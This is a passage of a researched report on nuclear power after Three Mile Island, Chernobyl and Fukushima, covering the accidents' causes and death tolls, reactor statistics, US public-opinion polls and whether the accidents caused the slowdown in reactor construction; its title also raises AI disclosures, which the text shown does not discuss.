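# Nuclear Power After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima: How Accidents Led to Restraint, and Whether AI Disclosures Could

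## The three accidents and what counts as restraint

A nuclear power station makes electricity from the heat that uranium atoms release when they split. Reactors first supplied electricity in the mid-1950s and spread quickly in the 1970s and 1980s. They produced more in 2025 than in any earlier year, but their share of the world's electricity has fallen from around 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to 9 per cent, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), a review by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association. Three accidents stand out: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Afterwards, some countries stopped building reactors or closed existing ones, while others kept building. How much the accidents contributed to these decisions depends partly on what happened at the three plants and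 partly on what counts as restraint.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because radioactive by-products in the fuel continue to decay. Just after shutdown, this decay produces 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, as it did at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. At Chernobyl, the chain reaction itself ran out of control.

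The accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of Unit 2. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They thought the system held too much water, when it held too little, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The reactor vessel and the concrete containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Most of what escaped was xenon and krypton, gases that do not settle on the ground or build up in the body.

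Two days later Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles to leave. Around 140,000 people left, far more than the advice covered. Nobody died. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator, the releases had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. The NRC's dose estimates, reproduced in Memorial University's *Radiation Exposure & Dosimetry at Three Mile Island Accident*, average about 1 millirem for the 2 million people in the area, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Someone standing at the site boundary throughout would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly a year's natural background. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, reports that Pennsylvania's health department followed more than 30,000 people who had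 lived within five miles and had found no unusual health trends when it closed its registry in 1997. The only effect researchers detected was psychological stress. Even so, the NRC credits the accident with sweeping changes to emergency planning, operator training and its own oversight of plants.

Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986 the operators of Unit 4 were testing whether the turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had disabled safety systems and let the reactor's power fall to a level at which its design was unstable. In this type of reactor, water boiling into steam sped up the chain reaction, and the control rods at first added power as they went in. Power surged within seconds, an explosion threw off the reactor's lid, and the core burned for about ten days with no containment building around it. At least 5 per cent of the core's radioactive material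 escaped and settled over many parts of Europe, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* (2026). Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people out of the area that year and about 220,000 more in later years.

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll range from dozens to tens of thousands, mainly because people count different things. Two workers died from the explosion, and 28 other people died within weeks from acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very large dose of radiation. Those 30 deaths are undisputed. According to the World Nuclear Association's summary, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which reviews the evidence for governments, attributes about 5,000 thyroid cancers to the accident, 15 of them fatal. These cancers occurred chiefly among people who had drunk milk containing radioactive iodine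 as children. Leukaemia was one of the main early worries because it appears sooner after exposure than other cancers, but UNSCEAR saw no apparent rise in the general population. It also judged that the great majority of people were unlikely to suffer serious harm.

Larger figures are projections. A small dose may raise a person's risk of cancer slightly, but cancer is so common that no study could pick out the extra cases, so analysts calculate them instead. A report for the campaign group Friends of the Earth Austria took UNSCEAR's estimate of the collective dose (everyone's doses added together), which was 400,000 person-sieverts, and multiplied it by a 10 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert to get 40,000 deaths, as The News International reported. Many radiation-protection bodies use about half that risk, which would give about 20,000. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of eight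 UN bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths, but only among the 600,000 or so people with the highest exposure, whereas the 40,000 covers all of Europe. All these calculations assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and never reaches zero. The 40,000 could be right, but counting patients could not confirm it. UNSCEAR declines to make such projections for low doses because it considers the uncertainties unacceptable.

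On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi's connection to the grid. The three running reactors shut down, and diesel generators powered the cooling. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the generators and electrical equipment. The cores of all three reactors melted over the following days, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three reactor buildings. The main long-lived contaminant was caesium-137. The plant released less than a quarter as much of it into the air as Chernobyl had, and the wind carried most of it out over the Pacific. The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave and later extended the order to a contaminated strip to the north-west. More than 150,000 people in Fukushima Prefecture left their homes.

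No one at Fukushima died of acute radiation syndrome. In 2018 Japan's government accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as grounds for compensation, without requiring proof that radiation had caused it. UNSCEAR's most recent full assessment, which the UN Information Service (2021) announced ten years after the accident, documented no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation and judged that any future cancers were unlikely to be discernible. The committee put the risks far below Chernobyl's because people had received much lower doses, according to World Nuclear News' *Latest data confirms 'indiscernible' impact of Fukushima radiation*. Kataoka's *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, written for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, however, calls the assessment "unilateral". Critics point to the thyroid cancers doctors found when screening the prefecture's children. UNSCEAR attributes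 these mostly to the sensitivity of the screening, which picks up small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The evacuation did more measurable harm than the radiation. More than 50 patients from hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the move. Japanese authorities have certified more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture as "disaster-related", a category that covers interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide among displaced people. Some of those people had fled the earthquake and tsunami rather than the reactors, so the nuclear accident accounts for only part of the total, though probably a large part. The tsunami killed about 18,000 people along the coast, a figure sometimes wrongly given as the toll of the nuclear accident.

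Regulators grade nuclear events on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Little radioactive material escaped from Three Mile Island, so its level 5 rating is based on the damage to its core. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7. Japan's regulator provisionally rated Fukushima level 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7 on 12 April, once it had better estimates of the release. Level 7 has no upper limit, so Chernobyl and Fukushima share a rating despite very different releases and numbers of radiation deaths.

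### From order to retirement

For most purposes, a reactor project begins with an order, which is a utility's contract for a new reactor. The regulator then reviews the design and the site and grants a licence, which usually takes several years. Construction start is the date workers pour the first structural concrete, and grid connection is the date the finished reactor first supplies electricity. Vogtle 3, in the US state of Georgia, went through these steps slowly. Its owners signed the contract in 2008, the NRC issued the licence in 2012, construction started in 2013 and the reactor was connected to the grid in 2023. Its licence allows it to run for 40 years, and American owners can apply for extensions of 20 years at a time.

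Building times vary widely. Among the reactors that reached the grid in 2025, Zhangzhou 2 in China took 62 months and Rajasthan 7 in India took 163. The World Nuclear Association links this gap to China's practice of building standard designs in series. The 16 reactors that started up between 2023 and 2025 took an average of 10.9 years, or 9.1 without one outlier. Those averages come from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey critical of the industry. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) summarises the survey from an anti-nuclear standpoint. Reactors that closed between 2021 and 2025 were on average 44.2 years old.

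Many projects never get that far. Developers have cancelled 562 gigawatts of nuclear capacity before it came online, slightly more than the 544 gigawatts that have ever operated, according to Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks energy projects. (A large reactor is about one gigawatt.)

An accident can stop new orders within months, while grid connections continue for another decade as utilities finish reactors already under construction. By Green's count, the world had 234 reactors under construction in 1979, and nuclear output grew fast through the 1980s despite Three Mile Island. Someone who dates the slowdown by grid connections rather than orders will therefore place it years later and may blame a different accident.

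### What counts as restraint

Restraint means deciding not to build or use a technology because of its dangers, even though it is available and offers gains. A country that cannot afford a reactor or whose grid is too small for one is not showing restraint. A utility that cancels a plant because demand for electricity has dropped isn't either. Global Energy Monitor attributes the cancellations to long timelines, cost overruns, regulatory hurdles and changing energy priorities, and only some of those are related to danger.

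Cancellations over cost are difficult to classify. Suppose a regulator tightens its rules after an accident, the rules make a half-built plant much more expensive, and the owner abandons it to save money. The owner's motive is financial, but fear of another accident helped raise the cost. It makes sense to call this restraint to the extent that the new rules caused the extra cost, which is often hard to establish.

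Restraint comes in three forms. In the mildest, utilities stop ordering new reactors but keep running existing plants. No government has to announce anything, which makes the cause hard to identify. In the United States, for example, orders had already fallen steeply before Three Mile Island.

A moratorium is a halt to new approvals or to operation that the authorities can later lift. Some moratoriums are laws, such as the ten-year ban on new plants that Swiss voters approved in 1990. Japan's moratorium after 2011 was largely a matter of practice. Reactors went offline for routine inspections and could not restart until they met new safety standards and, by custom, local governments consented. No reactors ran in Japan from September 2013 to August 2015.

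A phase-out is a political decision to close existing reactors by set dates and build no new ones. It costs more than the other forms of restraint because the country gives up plants that still work. It is also the hardest to undo, since a reactor seldom returns to service once dismantling has begun. Germany completed its phase-out on 15 April 2023, when its last three reactors shut down, according to GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation.

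Counting closed reactors is a poor way to find phase-outs. *Permanent Shutdown* (2026), a table from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, lists more closed reactors in the United States (41) and Britain (36), which still run reactors, than in Germany (33) and Italy (4), which no longer do. Reactors also close because they are old. According to the World Nuclear Association, three of the seven reactors that shut down in 2025 were small Russian units that had reached the end of their operating lives, and the other four, including three in Belgium, closed for political reasons.

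### The world's reactors in 2026

The IAEA counted 413 reactors with a combined capacity of 377.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Hunt (2026) in *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*. The country figures below come from two tables in the agency's database. *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (IAEA, 2026) is from January and gives a slightly higher total. *Under Construction* (IAEA, 2026) is from July.

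| Country | Operating | Suspended | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 58 | 0 | 37 |
| France | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 36 | 0 | 5 |
| South Korea | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| India | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| Canada | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 14 | 19 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| All others | 68 | 0 | 16 |
| World | 415 | 23 | 77 |

Published totals differ, largely because some include Japan's 19 suspended reactors, which are neither running nor permanently closed. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* includes them and lists 443 "operable" reactors worldwide. It also notes that work has stopped at six of the units it lists as under construction, in Argentina, Brazil, Japan and Ukraine.

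Nearly 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity were under construction in July 2026, the most in over 35 years, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report covered by Mojeed (2026) in *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development*. The 77 reactors being built are still less than a third of the number under construction in 1979, and they are concentrated in a few countries, with almost half in China. Over the past decade, 94 per cent of the reactors that began construction were of Chinese or Russian design, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026).

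Two in three of the world's operating reactors have run for more than 30 years and 45 per cent for more than 40, according to Liu and Meng (2026) in *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍*, a Chinese news report on the IAEA's figures. Nearly half therefore started up before or around the time of the Chernobyl accident. Hunt reports that 70 per cent of today's capacity is still running in 2060 in the IAEA's high projection, while almost two-thirds of today's reactors have closed by then in its low projection.

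## How reactor accidents changed public opinion

Nobody died at Three Mile Island, yet within weeks Americans went from favouring new nuclear plants by about two to one to being evenly split. Before the accident, psychologists had begun to study why some dangers frighten people more than others, and nuclear power was already the extreme case in their research.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised this research in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Slovic and colleagues had asked four groups of Americans to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery, handguns and swimming. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a business and community-service club ranked it eighth, and professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth.

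The experts' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year, but the other groups' ratings did not. The students and League members estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 items in an ordinary year, so their ratings didn't come from a belief that reactors were killing large numbers of people. But many of them expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths in an exceptionally bad year.

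Fear of disaster was only a partial explanation, since most of the 30 activities carry little risk of disaster. The researchers therefore asked about nine qualities of each risk, such as whether people took it on voluntarily, whether they could control it and whether the harm came at once or later. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. The experts described it much as everyone else did but, unlike everyone else, left these qualities out when they judged how risky it was.

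A larger study covered 81 hazards and 18 qualities. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups qualities whose scores rise and fall together, and found two main factors. The first was dread risk, which combines lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. The second was unfamiliarity. Hazards score high on it if people cannot observe them, if they are new or poorly understood, and if the harm is delayed. Reactor accidents scored high on both factors. Dread mattered more to laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Critics such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg have pointed out that the pattern fits group averages much better than it fits individuals.

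Slovic used the two factors to explain why a small accident can have large effects. A train crash that kills many people does little to change public opinion of trains, because people think they understand how trains fail. A minor reactor accident may alarm them far more if they take it as a sign that worse accidents will follow.

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by March 1979, so the estimate implied about a 1 in 40 chance of a melted core by then. After Three Mile Island, it was fair to conclude that the estimate was probably too low. However, the containment building had held, which was evidence that a melted core need not harm the public.

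Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, extended the idea from individuals to institutions. News organisations, agencies and campaigners pass on the signal and may strengthen it. The public's response then causes further losses, such as tighter rules and falling sales, which can far exceed the original damage. The framework is more useful for describing such episodes afterwards than for predicting which accident will set one off.

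The word "nuclear" may add to people's fear. A study covered in Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* found that people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its calculated risks and did not know which technology the numbers described. Dread could explain the difference, but people may also doubt official risk figures once they know who produced them.

### Five days at Three Mile Island

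Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, began reassuring people before it understood what had happened in the reactor. On Wednesday 28 March a company spokesman said there was no risk of a meltdown. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, repeated the company's assurance that the public was in no danger. By late afternoon he was telling reporters that the company had given the state conflicting information. About half the core had already melted, though nobody could establish this until engineers put cameras and drills into the reactor in the 1980s.

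On Thursday an NRC official told a press conference that the danger was over for people off the site. That same day workers drew a sample of cooling water and found signs of serious fuel damage.

On Friday morning operators vented radioactive gas, and a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above the plant. Officials at NRC headquarters mistook this for a reading outside the site and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. A few hours later, after speaking to the NRC's chairman, he advised pregnant women and small children to leave. When reporters pressed Jack Herbein, a vice-president of the utility, about the release, he said he didn't know why the company needed to tell them everything it did.

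By Saturday the main worry was a bubble of hydrogen at the top of the reactor vessel. Some NRC engineers calculated that oxygen was building up in it and that it could explode within days. Others disagreed, and the Associated Press reported the danger before they had settled the question. On Sunday the engineers found the error. Radiation produces oxygen in the water, but with so much hydrogen present, the oxygen soon recombines with the hydrogen, so the bubble could not explode. A resident following official statements would have heard on Thursday that the danger was over, on Friday that small children should leave, and on Saturday that the reactor might blow up.

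President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, toured the plant on Sunday. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), Carter reportedly told his staff that the accident was minor but would not say so publicly because he feared how anti-nuclear Democrats would react. The public had already heard several uninformed reassurances. If this anecdote is true, it missed a well-informed one from Carter.

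The Three Mile Island accident took up about 40 per cent of television evening news in the first week. On CBS, Walter Cronkite, the country's most trusted newsreader, told viewers that "the horror tonight is that it could get much worse". Poberejsky and Gex date that broadcast to the Wednesday, but it aired on the Friday, when the evacuation advice and the hydrogen bubble made such a warning plausible.

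Many people who watched news of the accident already had a similar story in mind from *The China Syndrome*, a thriller starring Jane Fonda and Jack Lemmon that had opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March, twelve days earlier. In the film, as Walker (2004) recounts in the NRC-sponsored history *Three Mile Island*, a television reporter witnesses a near-accident at a Californian reactor, the utility dismisses it as routine, and police kill the engineer who tries to expose the plant's faults. One character warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. The nuclear industry sent journalists information packs to rebut the film. After the accident, *Time* compared the real utility's statements to lines from the script.

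### The polls before and after 1979

Most Americans once accepted nuclear power. Walker reports that in February 1956, 69 per cent said they had no fear of a nuclear plant in their community, while 20 per cent were concerned. In a 1960 telephone survey, 64 per cent agreed that "atomic power should be used to produce electricity" and 6 per cent disagreed.

From 1975, the pollster Louis Harris asked people whether they would "favor or oppose the building of more nuclear power plants". The sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, who reviewed three decades of polls in 1994, put support before the Three Mile Island accident at about 60 per cent and opposition at about 30, and found an even split afterwards. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, shows that opposition was already rising in the months before the accident.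 In October 1978 Harris found for the first time that most people opposed a plant in their own community, by 56 per cent to 35.

In the Harris series, supporters of new plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. By August their lead was back to 19 points. In late October the Kemeny Commission, which Carter had appointed to investigate the accident, published its report, and opponents briefly moved ahead. In January 1980 supporters led by 12 points. About half of the initial effect on the gap had therefore disappeared within nine months, although a second round of news coverage had interrupted the recovery.

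Other answers barely changed. In the week after the accident, 30 per cent told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", against 28 per cent the previous October. When CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated Harris's question about a local plant, they got almost the same result as Harris had. *The China Syndrome* had also come out between those two polls, so neither the film nor the accident seems to have changed opinion much on that question. In a Cambridge Reports poll described in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42 per cent said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42 per cent said it had made no difference.

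Depending on the wording of the question, 50 to 75 per cent of people rejected the idea that the Three Mile Island accident was a freak event, as Slovic's account of signals would predict. Majorities said Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, had concealed the danger. The NRC did better, with 44 per cent rating its performance positively and 41 per cent negatively.

### After Chernobyl

Americans were ambivalent about new plants after 1979, and Chernobyl turned that ambivalence into opposition, as Rosa argues in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001). In a national poll in March 1999, thirteen years after the accident, 60 per cent still opposed building more plants, 26 per cent were in favour and 14 per cent were undecided.

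CBS polls show a similar fall. *Poll*, a 2011 CBS News analysis by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, reports that approval of new plants was 69 per cent in 1977, 34 per cent after Chernobyl and 57 per cent in 2008. The 1977 poll predates Three Mile Island, so Chernobyl accounts for only part of the 35-point drop. With the 1999 poll, these figures suggest that majority opposition to new plants lasted between 13 and 22 years. Chernobyl may not have sustained that opposition the whole time, since many people also worried about radioactive waste.

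Poll results also depend on how the question is worded. In 1994, when Gallup asked about "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity", 57 per cent were in favour and 37 per cent against. Using nuclear energy can mean keeping existing reactors, which is easier to accept than building more. Gallup also ran that poll with an industry body, the US Council for Energy Awareness.

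Support for nuclear power fell in Europe too. Hinderstein (2026), in *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later*, describes sharp declines in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium, and writes that in many places approval has never recovered. How strongly a country reacted did not depend on how much fallout it received.

McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, happened to have surveyed a small sample shortly before the Chernobyl accident and questioned them again just afterwards. Dread had risen, but people also thought the risk was better understood and rated its consequences as less severe. The rise in dread fits Slovic's theory, but the accident had made the danger more familiar, and the sample is too small to support much more than that.

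### Whether Fukushima explains the fall to 44 per cent

Gallup found that 62 per cent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy in March 2010 and 44 per cent in March 2016. The Fukushima accident happened between the two polls, but it may not explain the whole 18-point fall. Gallup (2023) and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, which adds the 2025 result, give the figures for the years in between.

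| Poll date | Favour (%) | Oppose (%) | Strongly oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | 62 | 33 | 16 |
| 3–6 March 2011 | 57 | 38 | 18 |
| March 2012 | 57 | 40 | 24 |
| March 2013 | 53 | 43 | 23 |
| March 2015 | 51 | 43 | 24 |
| March 2016 | 44 | 54 | 30 |
| March 2019 | 49 | 49 | 21 |
| March 2022 | 51 | 47 | 27 |
| March 2023 | 55 | 44 | 22 |
| March 2025 | 61 | 35 | 15 |

Support fell by five of the 18 points before the earthquake on 11 March 2011, and it was the same a year after the accident as just before it. It fell by the other 13 points between 2012 and 2016, with more than half of that drop in the final year. Measuring from 2010 also exaggerates the fall, because support peaked that year. Gallup took the 2010 poll shortly after President Obama had announced loan guarantees for two new reactors (Riffkin, 2015, *U.S. Support for Nuclear Energy at 51%*).

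Fukushima immediately reduced public support for nuclear power. In a Pew Research Center poll on 17–20 March 2011, 39 per cent favoured increased use of nuclear power, down from 47 per cent the previous October (Koch, 2011, *Public Support for Nuclear Power Falls Amid Japan Crisis*). CBS found 43 per cent approval for new plants, 14 points lower than in 2008. A Yale survey of Americans that May found support for new plants down 6 points from 2010 (Live Science, 2012, *Fukushima Disaster Chilled Opinions on Nuclear Power*).

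Some coverage may have overstated the drop. Fox News' *Poll finds increase in nuclear doubts, fears* compared the 57 per cent who favoured nuclear power just before the accident with the 44 per cent who favoured building plants just after it. The first figure came from Gallup's usual question about using nuclear power and the second from a question about construction, so part of the 13-point difference may come from the wording.

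The best evidence for a longer effect is that strong opposition rose from 18 to 24 per cent in the year after Fukushima (last column of the table), even though total opposition hardly changed. Some people who already disliked nuclear power may have hardened their views. But Gallup asked only half its sample the question in 2012, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the rise could be partly chance.

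Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, attributes the 2016 low in support to cheap petrol, which had reduced worry about energy to its lowest level in 15 years. Republican support fell from 68 to 53 per cent in a single year. Fukushima is unlikely to explain this, since it had happened five years earlier. The petrol explanation is plausible but untested. The United States makes very little of its electricity from oil, so cheap petrol could only have affected opinion through people's general sense of whether energy was scarce. Fukushima probably explains a sharp drop that lasted less than a year, but little of the six-year decline.

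### The recovery to 2026

By March 2025 support was back to 61 per cent in Gallup's poll, with 74 per cent of Republicans, 64 per cent of independents and 46 per cent of Democrats in favour. Gallup suggests that inflation since 2021 may have helped. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports a similar rise on the more demanding question of whether adults favoured more plants, from 43 per cent in 2020 to about six in ten in spring 2025.

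The 2026 polls had similar results, although their questions differed. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reported that in March, 46 per cent of respondents wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2013. In November, ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reported that worries about health, safety and waste had generally eased since 2018. It also reported that 81 per cent thought using nuclear energy "together with wind and solar" was important for affordable electricity, but this headline figure is less informative because the question combined nuclear power with two more popular sources.

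In March 2026, 53 per cent of Americans still opposed a nuclear plant in their area, while 45 per cent favoured one. Opponents' 8-point lead was much smaller than their 29-point lead in 2001 (Gallup, 2026) or the 21-point lead that Harris found in October 1978, before any of the three accidents.

### How reasonable the fear was

Rosalyn Yalow, a Nobel laureate who used radioactive tracers in medical research, called the reaction to Three Mile Island "unreasonable". Poberejsky and Gex recount her point that the largest dose anyone nearby could have received was less than a third of what a person gets from living in Colorado for a year. In one poll after the accident, 36 per cent of respondents thought the accident could end in a mushroom cloud, which is impossible because reactor fuel is far too dilute to explode like a bomb. People were much calmer about coal, which kills far more people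 per unit of electricity.

The public's reaction was arguably reasonable. Nobody can see or smell radiation, so people living near a reactor have to rely on what its operators and regulators tell them. The honesty and competence of those organisations are therefore part of the risk. At Three Mile Island the company gave assurances it had no basis for. It may not have been lying, but an operator that doesn't know the state of its own reactor gives neighbours as much reason to worry as one that hides it.

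Chernobyl gave people stronger grounds for distrust. Anyone who discounted official assurances after 1979 would have been right to do so at both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Soviet authorities knew the Chernobyl reactor design was unstable at low power and, as Hinderstein describes, hid this from the public and even the operators. They announced the accident only on 28 April, two days after the explosion, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. An independent commission concluded that the Fukushima disaster was "profoundly manmade" and that the people responsible could have foreseen and prevented it.

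Americans' demands after Three Mile Island were also fairly moderate. Only 15 to 20 per cent wanted every plant closed permanently and no more built, according to Resources. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, and no more than 26 per cent opposed new licences if the government required better safety standards. These are sensible demands from people who accept the technology but doubt the organisations running it.

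Some fears persisted after Pennsylvania's health department reported reassuring findings. Distrust of operators is a weaker justification for those fears, because the department had no stake in the plant. More than twenty years after the accident, Rosa noted that Three Mile Island was still a common answer when psychologists asked Americans what came to mind when they thought of nuclear power.

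## How much of the slowdown the accidents caused

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before either Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, which is a difficulty for accounts that blame one of these accidents for the slowdown. Many writers blame the accidents because construction slowed during the same decades in which the public turned against new reactors. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the end of nuclear plant construction in the United States to Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex put the end seven years earlier, arguing that Three Mile Island halted the growth of a fleet that was heading for 1,000 plants by 2000.

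### American orders before 1979

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after Three Mile Island. Orders had already fallen by 95 per cent before the accident. General Electric, one of the main manufacturers, had received none since 1975. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, add that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Utilities did not order another reactor that they went on to finish until the Vogtle contract of 2008.

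The slowdown happened mainly because demand for electricity grew much less than utilities had expected. Until the early 1970s it grew by about 7 per cent a year, so a utility ordering a plant in 1973 to open in 1983 could expect demand to double by then. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth dropped to around 3 per cent a year, which adds only about a third in ten years.

Utilities soon had more power stations than they needed. They normally aim for spare capacity equal to 15 to 20 per cent of peak demand, known as the reserve margin. Koomey and Hultman's figures show that the national margin jumped to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, then stayed between 30 and 41 per cent until at least 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity has little reason to order a reactor, whatever the public thinks of nuclear power.

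Borrowing also became very expensive. Interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981, and a reactor earns nothing during the years it takes to build. A 1978 federal law gave utilities another way to meet new demand by creating a market for electricity from independent producers.

Fear of accidents may still have contributed to the fall in orders before 1979. A fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and three General Electric engineers left the industry to join its opponents. Time reported that reactor costs had more than doubled, partly because of inflation and partly because of tighter regulation. If safety rules put buyers off, some of the decline counts as restraint, but Three Mile Island cannot have caused it.

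The accident might instead have prevented a recovery in reactor orders. Koomey and Hultman doubt that orders would have picked up without it, given the other problems utilities faced. Their case is strong for the early 1980s, when utilities had so much spare capacity, but weaker for later years, when utilities might have considered reactors again if they had not learned from Three Mile Island that an accident could turn a new plant into a huge loss.

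### Why utilities cancelled plants

Three Mile Island could have had a greater effect on plants that utilities had already ordered. *Three Mile Island: The Driver of US Nuclear Power's Decline?* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) found that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The accident therefore caused at most 60 per cent of them, and the true share must be lower because the pressures behind the earlier cancellations continued into the 1980s.

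According to *THE BIG PICTURE*, a history of abandoned plants (Patel, 2018), utilities cancelled more than 100 of about 230 proposed reactors, nearly half of them after construction had begun. Patel links some of these decisions directly to Three Mile Island. In 1980 Jersey Central Power & Light abandoned Forked River 1, in New Jersey, when it was less than 6 per cent complete. The company, which belonged to the same group as Three Mile Island's operator, Metropolitan Edison, cited financial difficulties that stemmed from the accident and feared that the NRC would refuse a licence or impose costly new rules. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in 1984 but never ran it commercially, because county officials decided after Three Mile Island that they could not evacuate the area safely.

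Other cancellations had little to do with the accident. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, scrapped eight unfinished reactors between 1982 and 1984 as demand weakened and costs rose. In Virginia, a utility had dropped Surry 3 and 4 in 1977 for reasons that became familiar after 1979: falling demand, labour problems, legal challenges from environmentalists and tighter NRC controls.

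Many cancellations are hard to attribute to a single cause. Carolina Power & Light abandoned two reactors at Shearon Harris in 1981 because of both expensive safety upgrades and weak demand, and nobody can say whether either would have been enough on its own. Owners' explanations may also be unreliable, because a utility that wanted its customers to pay for an abandoned plant had an incentive to blame regulators or an accident rather than its own forecasts.

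Koomey and Hultman point out that costs and delays also grew in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. This weakens the claim that Three Mile Island was the main cause of American utilities' costs and delays, though new safety rules could still have made them worse.

### Comparing countries

Researchers have tried to separate the effect of the accidents from other causes of the slowdown by comparing many countries over several decades. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, looked at how much reactor capacity each country began building each year. Fuhrmann (2012) studied why countries build reactors, in a paper whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Working Paper*. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted operating reactors in a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. Brutschin, Cherp and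 Jewell (2021), in *Failing the formative phase*, examined when countries opened their first sizeable reactor.

| Study | Countries and period | Outcome | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csereklyei | 31, 1965–2009 | Capacity of construction starts | No worldwide effect, large fall in the US | Worldwide fall |
| Fuhrmann | 123, 1965–2000 | Whether a country builds reactors | Fall | Fall |
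| Makarin and colleagues | 34, from the 1950s | Yearly change in operating reactors | Not estimated | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer per country per year |
| Brutschin and colleagues | 79, 1950–2018 | First sizeable reactor on the grid | Minor role | Minor role |

Csereklyei allowed the duration of each accident's effect to differ between countries. For each country, she tried every combination of durations for Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and a 1969 accident at Lucens, a small Swiss reactor. This took 30,504 regressions per country. She kept the combination that fitted best, then put the countries into a single model that also accounted for each country's energy consumption and its construction starts the year before.

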